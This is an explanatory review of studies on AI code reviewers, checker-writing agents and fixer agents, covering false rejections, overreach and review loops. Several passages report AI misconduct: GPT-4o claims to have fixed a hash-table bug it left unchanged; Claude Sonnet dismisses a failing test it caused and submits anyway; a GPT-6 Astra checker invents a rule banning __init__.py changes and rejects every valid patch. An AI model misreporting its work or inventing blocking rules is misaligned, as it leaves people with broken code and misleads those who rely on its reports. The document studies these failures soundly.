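Abstaining probably prevented some false rejections in the cascade. Llama abstained on seven correct patches, and it rejected 19 of the 20 correct patches on which it gave a verdict. But it should have abstained far more often, and the option to answer "uncertain" helps little when a model is confident in its wrong verdicts.

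### Running the reviewer's proposed fix

When a reviewer objects to a patch and proposes a fix, running the fix can sometimes help check the objection. Jin and Chen found that models rejected correct code much more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. They then built a filter that runs the proposed fix alongside the original program.

Suppose the earlier reviewer that rejected `initials` over two spaces in a row proposes skipping empty words:

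```python
def initials(name):
    return "".join(word[0] + "." for word in name.split() if word)
```

Both versions return `A.L.` for "Ada Lovelace", however many spaces separate the words. The fix changes nothing, so the objection was probably mistaken.

The filter runs both programs on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description:

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
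|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the original |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and lets the reviewer judge again up to twice; otherwise keeps the rejection |

Averaged over the five models, the error rates changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Correct programs rejected | Buggy programs accepted |
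|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% → 16.3% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% → 28.9% | 4.4% → 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% → 24.0% | 14.5% → 16.5% |

The filter prevented more than half of the false rejections and let through few additional bugs. The filter only turns rejections into acceptances, but Gemini accepted fewer buggy programs on two of the benchmarks after filtering, so some of the change has another cause, such as variation between runs.

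This experiment has the same limitation as giving reviewers the official test results. The filter uses the benchmark's own tests, which the benchmark's correct solutions should pass. A team with such tests could run them without a reviewer and would reject hardly any correct programs. The remaining false rejections probably come from incorrect generated tests or from fixes that changed the program's behaviour.

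In a real project, the filter would have to rely on the project's existing tests and on generated ones. If the original and the fix behaved identically on all of them, either the reviewer's objection was false or no test covered the situation it described. The comparison would still be useful when the reviewer names a specific input, because that input can be used in a test.

### Tracing the code without running it

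Running a project's code can take a lot of work, since each project needs its own environment. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tests whether an agent can get reliable results without running the project's code. The agent compares two patches for the same issue and predicts whether they would pass and fail the same tests. It can search the repository, read the tests and run small separate Python scripts.

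The standard prompt doesn't specify how the agent should reason. The other prompt contains a template for what the paper calls semi-formal reasoning. Before writing its conclusion, the agent has to state what each patch changes, trace each relevant test through both patches, and, if it judges that the patches differ, give a test that distinguishes them.

In one Django task, the program has to print the last two digits of a year, including years before 1000. The two patches replace the old code with these lines:

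```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]    # Patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)       # Patch 2
```

Under the standard prompt, the agent assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and concluded that both patches print 76 for the year 476. When it had to trace the call, it found that the same file defines another function named `format`, which takes a date and crashes when given a number, so only the second patch works.

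Ugare and Chandra first tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs of patches chosen to be difficult. The template raised its accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the agent took about 28 steps per pair instead of 10. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The published percentages imply that Opus called 7 equivalent pairs different, down from 22, and missed 12 real differences, down from 15.

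A second experiment compared 200 patches written by an agent, half of them correct, with the reference patches:

| How the verifier worked | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the issue and the patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
| One answer, with the full text of the changed files | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| Exploring the repository, standard prompt | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| Exploring the repository, template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

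For Opus, access to the repository made almost no difference until the prompt template required it to trace the code. This agrees with Mahmud's finding that reviewers of chip designs did better when they reasoned before giving a verdict. But the template made Sonnet slightly worse at a separate task, locating bugs in Java projects.

The verifier had an easier task than an ordinary reviewer because it could read both the official tests and the reference patch. The method is better suited to training pipelines, where the right fix is already known and the aim is to avoid running thousands of programs. The remaining errors show the limits of reading code without running it. Opus sometimes stopped tracing the code too early, or guessed what an outside library did from its function names. In other cases, it noticed a real difference but wrongly decided that no test would be affected.

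### When an agent writes the checking program

A reviewer could instead ask an agent to write a program that judges any patch for a task. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on this in *VerifierBench*. The agent received the same instructions and environment as an agent solving the task, and its program had to return a pass or a fail. The researchers then ran the program on hidden solutions, some valid and some not.

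The programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote accepted 1,012 of the 1,566 valid solutions, explicitly rejected 545 (35%) and gave no usable verdict on 9. However, only 190 of these solutions are code patches. The rest are mostly calls to software tools, or actions in simulated settings such as a bank or a shop. On the 47 coding tasks, which come from SWE-bench Verified, the rates averaged over tasks were:

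| Model | Valid patches accepted | Invalid patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 54.5% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0% | 93.6% |

All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid patches than at accepting valid ones. GPT-5.6-sol's result is close to that of Lu and colleagues, who found that tests written by the same model accepted about half of the correct patches. The best models did much better than Guo and colleagues' cascade, but the results are hard to compare because the invalid patches in VerifierBench include unrepaired code and deliberate attacks on the checker, some of which may be easier to recognise than a strong agent's mistake.

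For the nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of the false rejections, across all types of task, came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, between 68 and 75 of its 222 programs rejected every solution. A checking program is therefore often either sound or useless, and running it on one solution known to be correct would expose most of the useless ones. For a new bug, though, the agent has to write that solution itself.

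For a Django bug that affected database queries, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that rejected any patch changing a file named `__init__.py`. That filename was on the program's list of protected files, apparently to stop patches from interfering with the tests. But Django also keeps ordinary source code in files with that name, and the reference patch changes one of them. The program rejected all four valid patches without running them.

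GPT-6 Astra had tested its program on a patch it wrote itself, and the program accepted the patch. But that patch changed `query.py`, so it never triggered the rule against changing `__init__.py`. In another run on the same task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that protected the test files without banning changes to `__init__.py`, and that program judged all 14 patches correctly.

Yin and colleagues recommend tracing every condition in a checking program back to the task's requirements, and testing the program on solutions that vary whatever the task leaves open. Here, that would have meant testing it on a valid patch that changes `fields/__init__.py` instead of `query.py`. They did not test how much this would help, and an agent that wrongly believes a file is off limits may not think to write a patch that changes it.

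## What follows when a reviewer rejects a patch that passed its tests

A reviewer can be right to reject a patch that passed its tests, because the patch may still be wrong or too untidy to maintain.

### What maintainers would merge

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the patches, 265 had passed the official tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, although they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

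After an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency, the merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the score from the official tests. METR had also given the maintainers 47 patches by human developers that the projects had adopted years earlier, and they approved only 68%, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. Without this adjustment, the gap is 34.9 points. Together, the two gaps imply that the models solved about 58% of the tasks according to the tests, and that the maintainers would have merged patches for about 23%, which is roughly 40% of the patches that passed.

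If adoption proved that a patch was correct, these maintainers would have a false rejection rate of 32%. But some of their rejections may have been reasonable. A project's standards can change, and the maintainers had to review the patches without the project's usual automatic checks. On average, they also rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the objections probably concerned details. Either way, one maintainer's verdict doesn't reliably show whether a patch is correct. A reviewer model that predicted one maintainer's decisions perfectly would still appear to make mistakes if it were scored against another's.

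The adjustment also adds uncertainty. With only 47 human patches, the true approval rate could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers were as inconsistent about the models' patches as about the human ones. The gap would probably remain despite these problems, but 24.2 points is only a rough estimate of its size.

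The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. Some patches failed to fix the problem, and others broke unrelated code. Better tests could in principle expose both faults. The maintainers rejected another group for poor code quality, which includes verbose code and code that ignores the project's conventions. These patches might behave perfectly, so testing their behaviour can't show whether the maintainer was right to reject them.

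The models had one attempt each and couldn't respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches during review. A low merge rate therefore doesn't mean that the rejected patches were useless, and METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Standards may also have differed between reviewers. The adjusted gap was 43 points for pytest, which had a single maintainer in the study, and 18 points for scikit-learn.

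### Test suites that never check the change

Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, but an ordinary project often has none for a given change. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, tested three models on 212 past changes to eight C projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Each model received the developers' description of the change and the function's name and file, and had one attempt at each change.

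The researchers could run a project's test suite on 143 of GPT-4o's 212 patches, and 124 of these passed. Two researchers then read all 212, compared them with the developers' versions and traced what they did on relevant inputs. They judged only 69 correct. The counts for each project imply that more than half of the 124 passing patches were wrong. Most of these wrong patches were for FFmpeg, where all 56 testable patches passed but only 10 of the full 75 were correct.

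Many of the developers' original changes didn't add a test for the fix, so the suites checked only that the rest of the program still worked. GPT-4o returned the code unchanged in 15 cases, and unchanged code passes any suite it passed before. In one of these cases, a hash table could crash when it compared a missing key. GPT-4o left the function as it was and claimed to have fixed the bug.

GPT-4o is an old model, and the other two were small enough to run on a laptop, so current agents would probably do much better. But a stronger model doesn't make a test suite more informative. If no test covers the change, passing the suite gives a reviewer almost no reason to trust the change.

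Like test suites, code scanners can miss problems that reviewers catch. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, reports that reviewers rejected 55% of one tool's revisions that had satisfied the scanner CodeQL. In another tool, a final approval step stopped 249 incorrect fixes. These figures support having a second judge, but they don't measure how many good changes the reviewers or the approval step stopped.

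### When the fixer changes too much

Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) examines how code changes in response to review comments. Imbue, an AI company, built a pipeline of three agents and ran it on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro. An implementer wrote a patch, a reviewer commented on it, and a fixer revised it in response. Each agent worked in its own environment and could not see the others' conversations. The fixer could run the project's existing tests but could not see the official ones. Imbue scored the patch on the official tests before and after the revision.

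The mean score did not change significantly, and the score stayed the same in more than 70% of trials. Some revisions that left the score unchanged still improved the code. In one case, the reviewer noticed that a program repeated its setup every time someone asked for its version number, which was wasteful but didn't affect the test results. Review also raised the score on some tasks. One patch to Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, passed 22 of 23 tests, and all four versions of the fixer used the reviewer's comments to pass the last one.

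Imbue then took 15 tasks on which the implementer's patch already passed every test. The reviewer commented on 8 of these patches, asking for more tests on six and raising possible errors in the code on the other two. After the fixer's revisions, one of the patches no longer passed all the tests.

Even a harmless review comment can lead a model to break a working patch. The web browser qutebrowser had a bug that made it misread percentages in colour descriptions. Claude Opus fixed the bug and passed all the tests, and the reviewer asked for new tests covering percentages and extreme values. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also changed how the code rounds numbers. The new rounding made one test fail on the colour `rgba(255, 255, 255, 1.0)`. Sonnet saw the failure, decided it was unrelated to its changes, and submitted the patch.

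Imbue calls this overreach, meaning the fixer changes more than the comment requires. The reviewer's request was reasonable, and the existing tests caught the fixer's mistake. A simple program could have prevented the damage by comparing test results before and after the revision and rejecting any revision that made a passing test fail.

Longer comments seem to encourage overreach. On another Ansible task, the implementer's patch passed 16 of 17 tests, and the reviewer pointed out a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. When Sonnet saw only a summary of these comments, it fixed all three with four lines of changes to the source code, and the patch still passed 16 tests. When it saw the full explanation, it restructured the code across eight files. That patch passed only 8 tests and failed all 9 that checked the requested change.

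Imbue repeated this comparison on 16 tasks. The summaries were under 1,000 characters long, while the full comments had more than 6,000:

| Fixer | Comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Claude Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Claude Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Claude Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

A fixer that rewrites code to satisfy a minor comment has more chances to break something, though some problems do need a large fix. Imbue also tried telling the fixer to address an issue only when it was confident, or to skip any issue it could not fix safely. Every version of this instruction reduced Sonnet's overreach and eliminated its worst regressions, but made little difference to Opus. A fixer with this instruction may also skip real problems, which then need a person's attention.

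These experiments are small. One regression among eight revised patches is compatible with a true regression rate anywhere from under 1% to about 50%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, so some of the scores may also be misleading. Imbue's post describes Vet, the reviewer in the experiment on 15 passing patches, as an open-source review agent but does not name its developer, so Imbue may or may not have been testing its own tool.

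### Counting the fixes and the breakages

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested how often a review repairs or breaks a program on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench. One model wrote a draft, then a model read it and returned a final program, which could be the original or a new version. The reviewer could not run the code. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed their own drafts and each other's:

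| Writer | Reviewer | Correct drafts | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

A review improves the total only if it satisfies this condition:

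wrong drafts × share fixed > correct drafts × share broken

When most drafts are already correct, a reviewer that breaks even a small share of the correct ones can break more programs than it fixes. Opus had only ten wrong drafts. If GPT-5.5 had fixed all ten and still broken 13 correct ones, the number of correct programs would have fallen by three. GPT-5.5's own drafts left 33 programs to fix, so both reviewers raised the total even though they broke a few.

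Xiang and colleagues read some of the revisions and noticed that helpful reviews often repaired one detail, while harmful ones tended to replace a working method. For example, Opus solved a problem about medians with a sorted list, but GPT-5.5 replaced the list with a heap and the new program failed. The researchers did not count how often this happened. They point out that the reviewer always had to write a complete program, which may have encouraged unnecessary rewriting, and they suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs any change.

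A few of the fixes had little to do with the quality of the algorithm. In one, Opus removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading GPT-5.5's program. The results also come from short contest problems and one pair of models, so the exact rates probably don't apply to patches in large projects.

### Adding a reviewer to a test suite

Suppose agents write 1,000 patches, of which 600 are correct. The test suite passes 580 of the correct patches and 120 of the wrong ones. A reviewer model then reads the 700 patches that passed and rejects 69% of the wrong ones and 62% of the correct ones, the rates Guo and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1 when given unchecked structured notes. Patches on which the reviewer abstains count as accepted.

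| Group | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patches | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Passed the tests | 580 | 120 | 83% |
| Passed the tests, and the reviewer accepted | 220 | 37 | 86% |
| Passed the tests, but the reviewer rejected | 360 | 83 | 81% |

The tests raise the share of correct patches from 60% to 83%. The reviewer raises it only to 86% and discards 360 correct patches, which make up four out of five of its rejections.

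The likelihood ratio shows why. It compares how often the reviewer rejects wrong patches with how often it rejects correct ones:

likelihood ratio = catch rate / false rejection rate = 0.69 / 0.62 ≈ 1.1

The odds that a patch is wrong after a rejection equal the odds before the review multiplied by this ratio. In this example, there are 120 wrong patches for every 580 correct ones before the review, so a rejection raises the odds from about 0.21 to about 0.23. A ratio of 1 would mean that the rejection carried no information. For a rejection to be more likely right than wrong here, the ratio would have to exceed 580/120, or about 4.8.

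The result depends heavily on the two rates, and the false rejection rate comes from only 32 correct patches. Given the sampling error in both rates, the likelihood ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.5. The catch rate may also be too high for this example, because Guo and colleagues' wrong patches all failed the official tests and some were empty. Wrong patches that have already passed a test suite should be harder to recognise.

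In Shen and colleagues' experiment with Django patches that had passed the official tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 of 55 wrong patches and 2 of 35 correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 9. At those rates, it would reject 63 wrong patches and 33 correct ones from the same 700, and about 91% of the patches it accepted would be correct. It catches fewer wrong patches than the first reviewer, but its rejections are much stronger evidence that a patch is wrong. Its false rejection rate is uncertain because it is based on only two wrongly rejected patches.

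A reviewer's effect also depends on what happens to the patches it rejects. Suppose a fixer revises all 443 patches that the first reviewer rejected, of which 360 were correct and 83 were wrong. If it breaks one in eight of the correct ones, as in Imbue's tiny sample, it breaks 45, and it would have to repair 45 of the wrong ones to make up for that. If a person reads the rejected patches instead, the reviewer may do less damage, but that person has to sort through the 360 correct patches to find the 83 wrong ones.

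### Repeated rounds of review

A project might ask for several reviews and accept a patch only if it passes all of them. If *f* is the false rejection rate and each verdict is independent, a correct patch survives *n* rounds with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table applies this to the 700 patches that passed the tests, with no revisions between rounds:

| Rounds | Accepted with the GPT-4.1 rates | Accepted with the Opus 5.5 rates |
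|---|---|---|
| 1 | 220 correct, 37 wrong | 547 correct, 57 wrong |
| 2 | 84 correct, 12 wrong | 516 correct, 27 wrong |
| 3 | 32 correct, 4 wrong | 486 correct, 13 wrong |

With the GPT-4.1 rates, three rounds reject about 95% of the correct patches. With the Opus rates, they reject 16% of the correct patches and 89% of the wrong ones, which could be a worthwhile tradeoff. But a model that reviews the same code repeatedly usually gives the same verdict, as Mahmud found with chip designs, so a second review by the same model would add fewer false rejections and catch fewer additional mistakes than the table suggests.

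More often, a fixer revises the patch after each rejection until the reviewer accepts it. Suppose again that each unnecessary revision breaks a correct patch one time in eight, and that the verdicts are independent. With a false rejection rate of 62%, a correct patch has a 17% chance of breaking before the reviewer accepts it. With the Opus rate of 6%, the chance is under 1%. The damage could be greater if the reviewer keeps repeating a mistaken objection, because the loop may not end until the fixer changes the code to satisfy that objection.

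Long sequences of revisions may damage code. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, 2026) found that 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model, lost behaviour that had worked earlier in the conversation. But later turns in those conversations introduced new requirements, so they are harder than responding to comments about a fixed task.

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied a setup closer to a review loop, in which models repeatedly revised files that configure cloud servers, using a list of security checks as feedback. In the main setting, the revisions caused 2,639 regressions, in which a check that had passed began to fail. Later revisions corrected 967 of these (37%), usually in the next round. Some checks on access permissions alternated between passing and failing because each revision satisfied one group of checks at the expense of another.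 An agent in this position could keep working without getting closer to a correct file, so the loop should keep the best version so far rather than the latest.

The reviewer can also become less reliable as the conversation gets longer. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark of code review over several rounds, most models became worse at identifying defects between the second and tenth rounds. They sometimes stopped mentioning a defect before anyone had fixed it. A reviewer may therefore eventually accept a patch only because it has lost track of an earlier complaint.

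### How developers respond to automated reviews

CodeRabbit is a tool that comments automatically on proposed changes on GitHub. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied 31,073 CodeRabbit comments from 239 projects that developers had replied to. Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments and rejected 56.3%. The other 7.3% started a discussion between people.

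The most common reason for rejecting a comment, at 43.3% of rejections, was that the problem it described didn't exist. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a program might request new pages of data forever. The developer replied that the loop would end because the server tells the program when there are no more pages. CodeRabbit had missed this information, which was not in the code it was reviewing.

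Another 52% of rejections concerned deliberate compromises, personal preferences or work outside the scope of the change. For example, CodeRabbit suggested better error handling in a function, and the developer answered that the code was only a prototype. The suggestion was technically correct, but the developer had already decided against the extra work.

The 56.3% is not a false rejection rate, because a comment doesn't necessarily reject the whole patch and a developer can be wrong to dismiss it. The study also covers only about 9% of the 332,693 comments CodeRabbit made in these projects. Developers may fix obvious problems without replying and write back mainly when they disagree. GPT-5.1 classified almost all of the replies, and its labels agreed well but not perfectly with human labels on a sample. The data end in September 2025, and the share of accepted comments had been rising by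 about half a percentage point a month.

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, give a much more favourable figure for three other tools, Copilot, Cursor and Codex, classing 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71%) as useful. But they counted a comment as useful if a developer marked the discussion as resolved, which developers can do without changing the code. They also included comments that nobody had answered. The difference between 36% and 71% is therefore weak evidence of which tools are better. Both studies found that incorrect suggestions and deliberate design choices were common reasons for not following a comment. Cynthia and colleagues also found that developers acted on long comments less often, whereas the long comments in Imbue's experiment led a fixer to change more code.

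A system called Sashiko reviews Linux kernel patches sent to public mailing lists. Its developers tested it on bugs corrected by the 1,000 most recent changes labelled as fixes. Running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it found 53.6% of these bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. The test used only patches known to be wrong, so it doesn't show how often Sashiko objects to correct ones. Based on a limited manual check, its developers estimate that the false alarm rate is "well within 20% range", and they describe most false alarms as a grey area.

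Readers of the Linux news site LWN disagreed about the harm these false alarms might do. One reader, iabervon, argued that a convincing false alarm could lead a developer to introduce a bug, so catching half of the existing bugs would not guarantee better code. Paf (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, replied that, in their experience, Sashiko rarely made a confident claim that turned out to be wrong. Neither reader had data on how often developers break code in response to Sashiko.

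The benefit of such a tool also depends on what it replaces. *Learning From Developers* (2026) sampled discussions from the kernel's memory management mailing list and found that, in every year from 2015 to 2025, more than half of the patches received no reply. Even an unreliable reviewer might be useful if the alternative is no review, as long as a developer checks its comments before changing the code.

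### When to ask for a failing test

An objection is easier to check if it names an input and the result that the program should give. The earlier objection that two spaces between the names make `initials` crash can become a test, and so can a claim that the function mishandles a hyphenated name:

```python
assert initials("Ada  Lovelace") == "A.L."
assert initials("Mary-Jane Smith") == "M.J.S."
```

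The first test passes, so the first objection is false and nobody needs to change the code. The second fails because the function returns `M.S.`, but the function may still be correct, since the task may not say how to treat a hyphen. Someone has to check the expected result against the requirements.

This check matters because models often write tests that check for the wrong behavior. In Guo and colleagues' cascade, failing a generated test multiplied the odds that a patch was wrong by only about 1.4. In the example with 700 passing patches, most rejections would still be mistaken even if each were backed by a failing test of that quality. The 1.4 estimate comes from just 21 patches, but it gives no reason to trust a failing test automatically.

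A project could handle objections about behaviour as follows:

1. The reviewer gives an input, the expected result and the requirement that supports it.
2. A program runs this as a test on the patch. If the test passes, the project drops the objection.
3. If the test fails, a person or a separate agent compares the expected result with the requirement.
4. If the expected result is right, the fixer revises the patch. The project accepts the revision only if the new test passes and every test that passed before still passes.

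Suppose the GPT-4.1 reviewer could support half of its 83 correct rejections with a valid test, and that a faulty test was accepted in support of one in twenty of its 360 mistaken rejections. The project would then reject about 42 wrong patches and 18 correct ones. About 88% of the accepted patches would be correct, slightly more than without the procedure, and the project would keep 562 correct patches instead of 220. The shares of one half and one in twenty are invented, and the benefit depends on keeping faulty tests rare.

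Asking for a test makes the most sense when the existing tests are strong and the reviewer often objects to correct code. When no test covers the change, as with many of Chong and colleagues' commits, passing the tests gives less reason to doubt the reviewer. An objection that anyone can confirm by reading the patch, such as an empty patch or an undefined name, needs no new test.

Whether to act on an objection also depends on the possible harm. Let *p* be the probability that the objection is right, *L* the harm from ignoring a real fault and *K* the harm from acting on a false objection. Acting is worthwhile if *pL* > (1 − *p*)*K*. After a rejection by the GPT-4.1 reviewer in the example, *p* is about 19%, so acting is worthwhile only if *L* is more than about 4.3 times *K*. That could easily be true of a security flaw. Some security flaws and timing errors are hard to reproduce, so dropping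 every objection not backed by a test would discard some of the most serious ones. A person could examine these objections before a fixer changes anything, which would keep *K* low.

A request for more tests, like the six in Imbue's experiment, is an objection to the test suite and gives no evidence that the code is wrong. The project can let the fixer add tests but not edit the source code. This restriction would have prevented the regression in the qutebrowser case. If a new test then failed, the project would have a specific behaviour to investigate.

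Someone has to judge whether code is readable enough, whether a shortcut is acceptable in a prototype, and whether a change belongs in the current patch, because tests can't settle these questions. Tests can measure some of the consequences, such as how much slower a simpler method runs, but not whether the simplicity justifies the slower speed. Someone also has to choose the required behaviour when a task leaves it open. A test can check that the initials for a hyphenated name are `M.S.` or that they are `M.J.S.`, but only after the people responsible for the project have chosen one.
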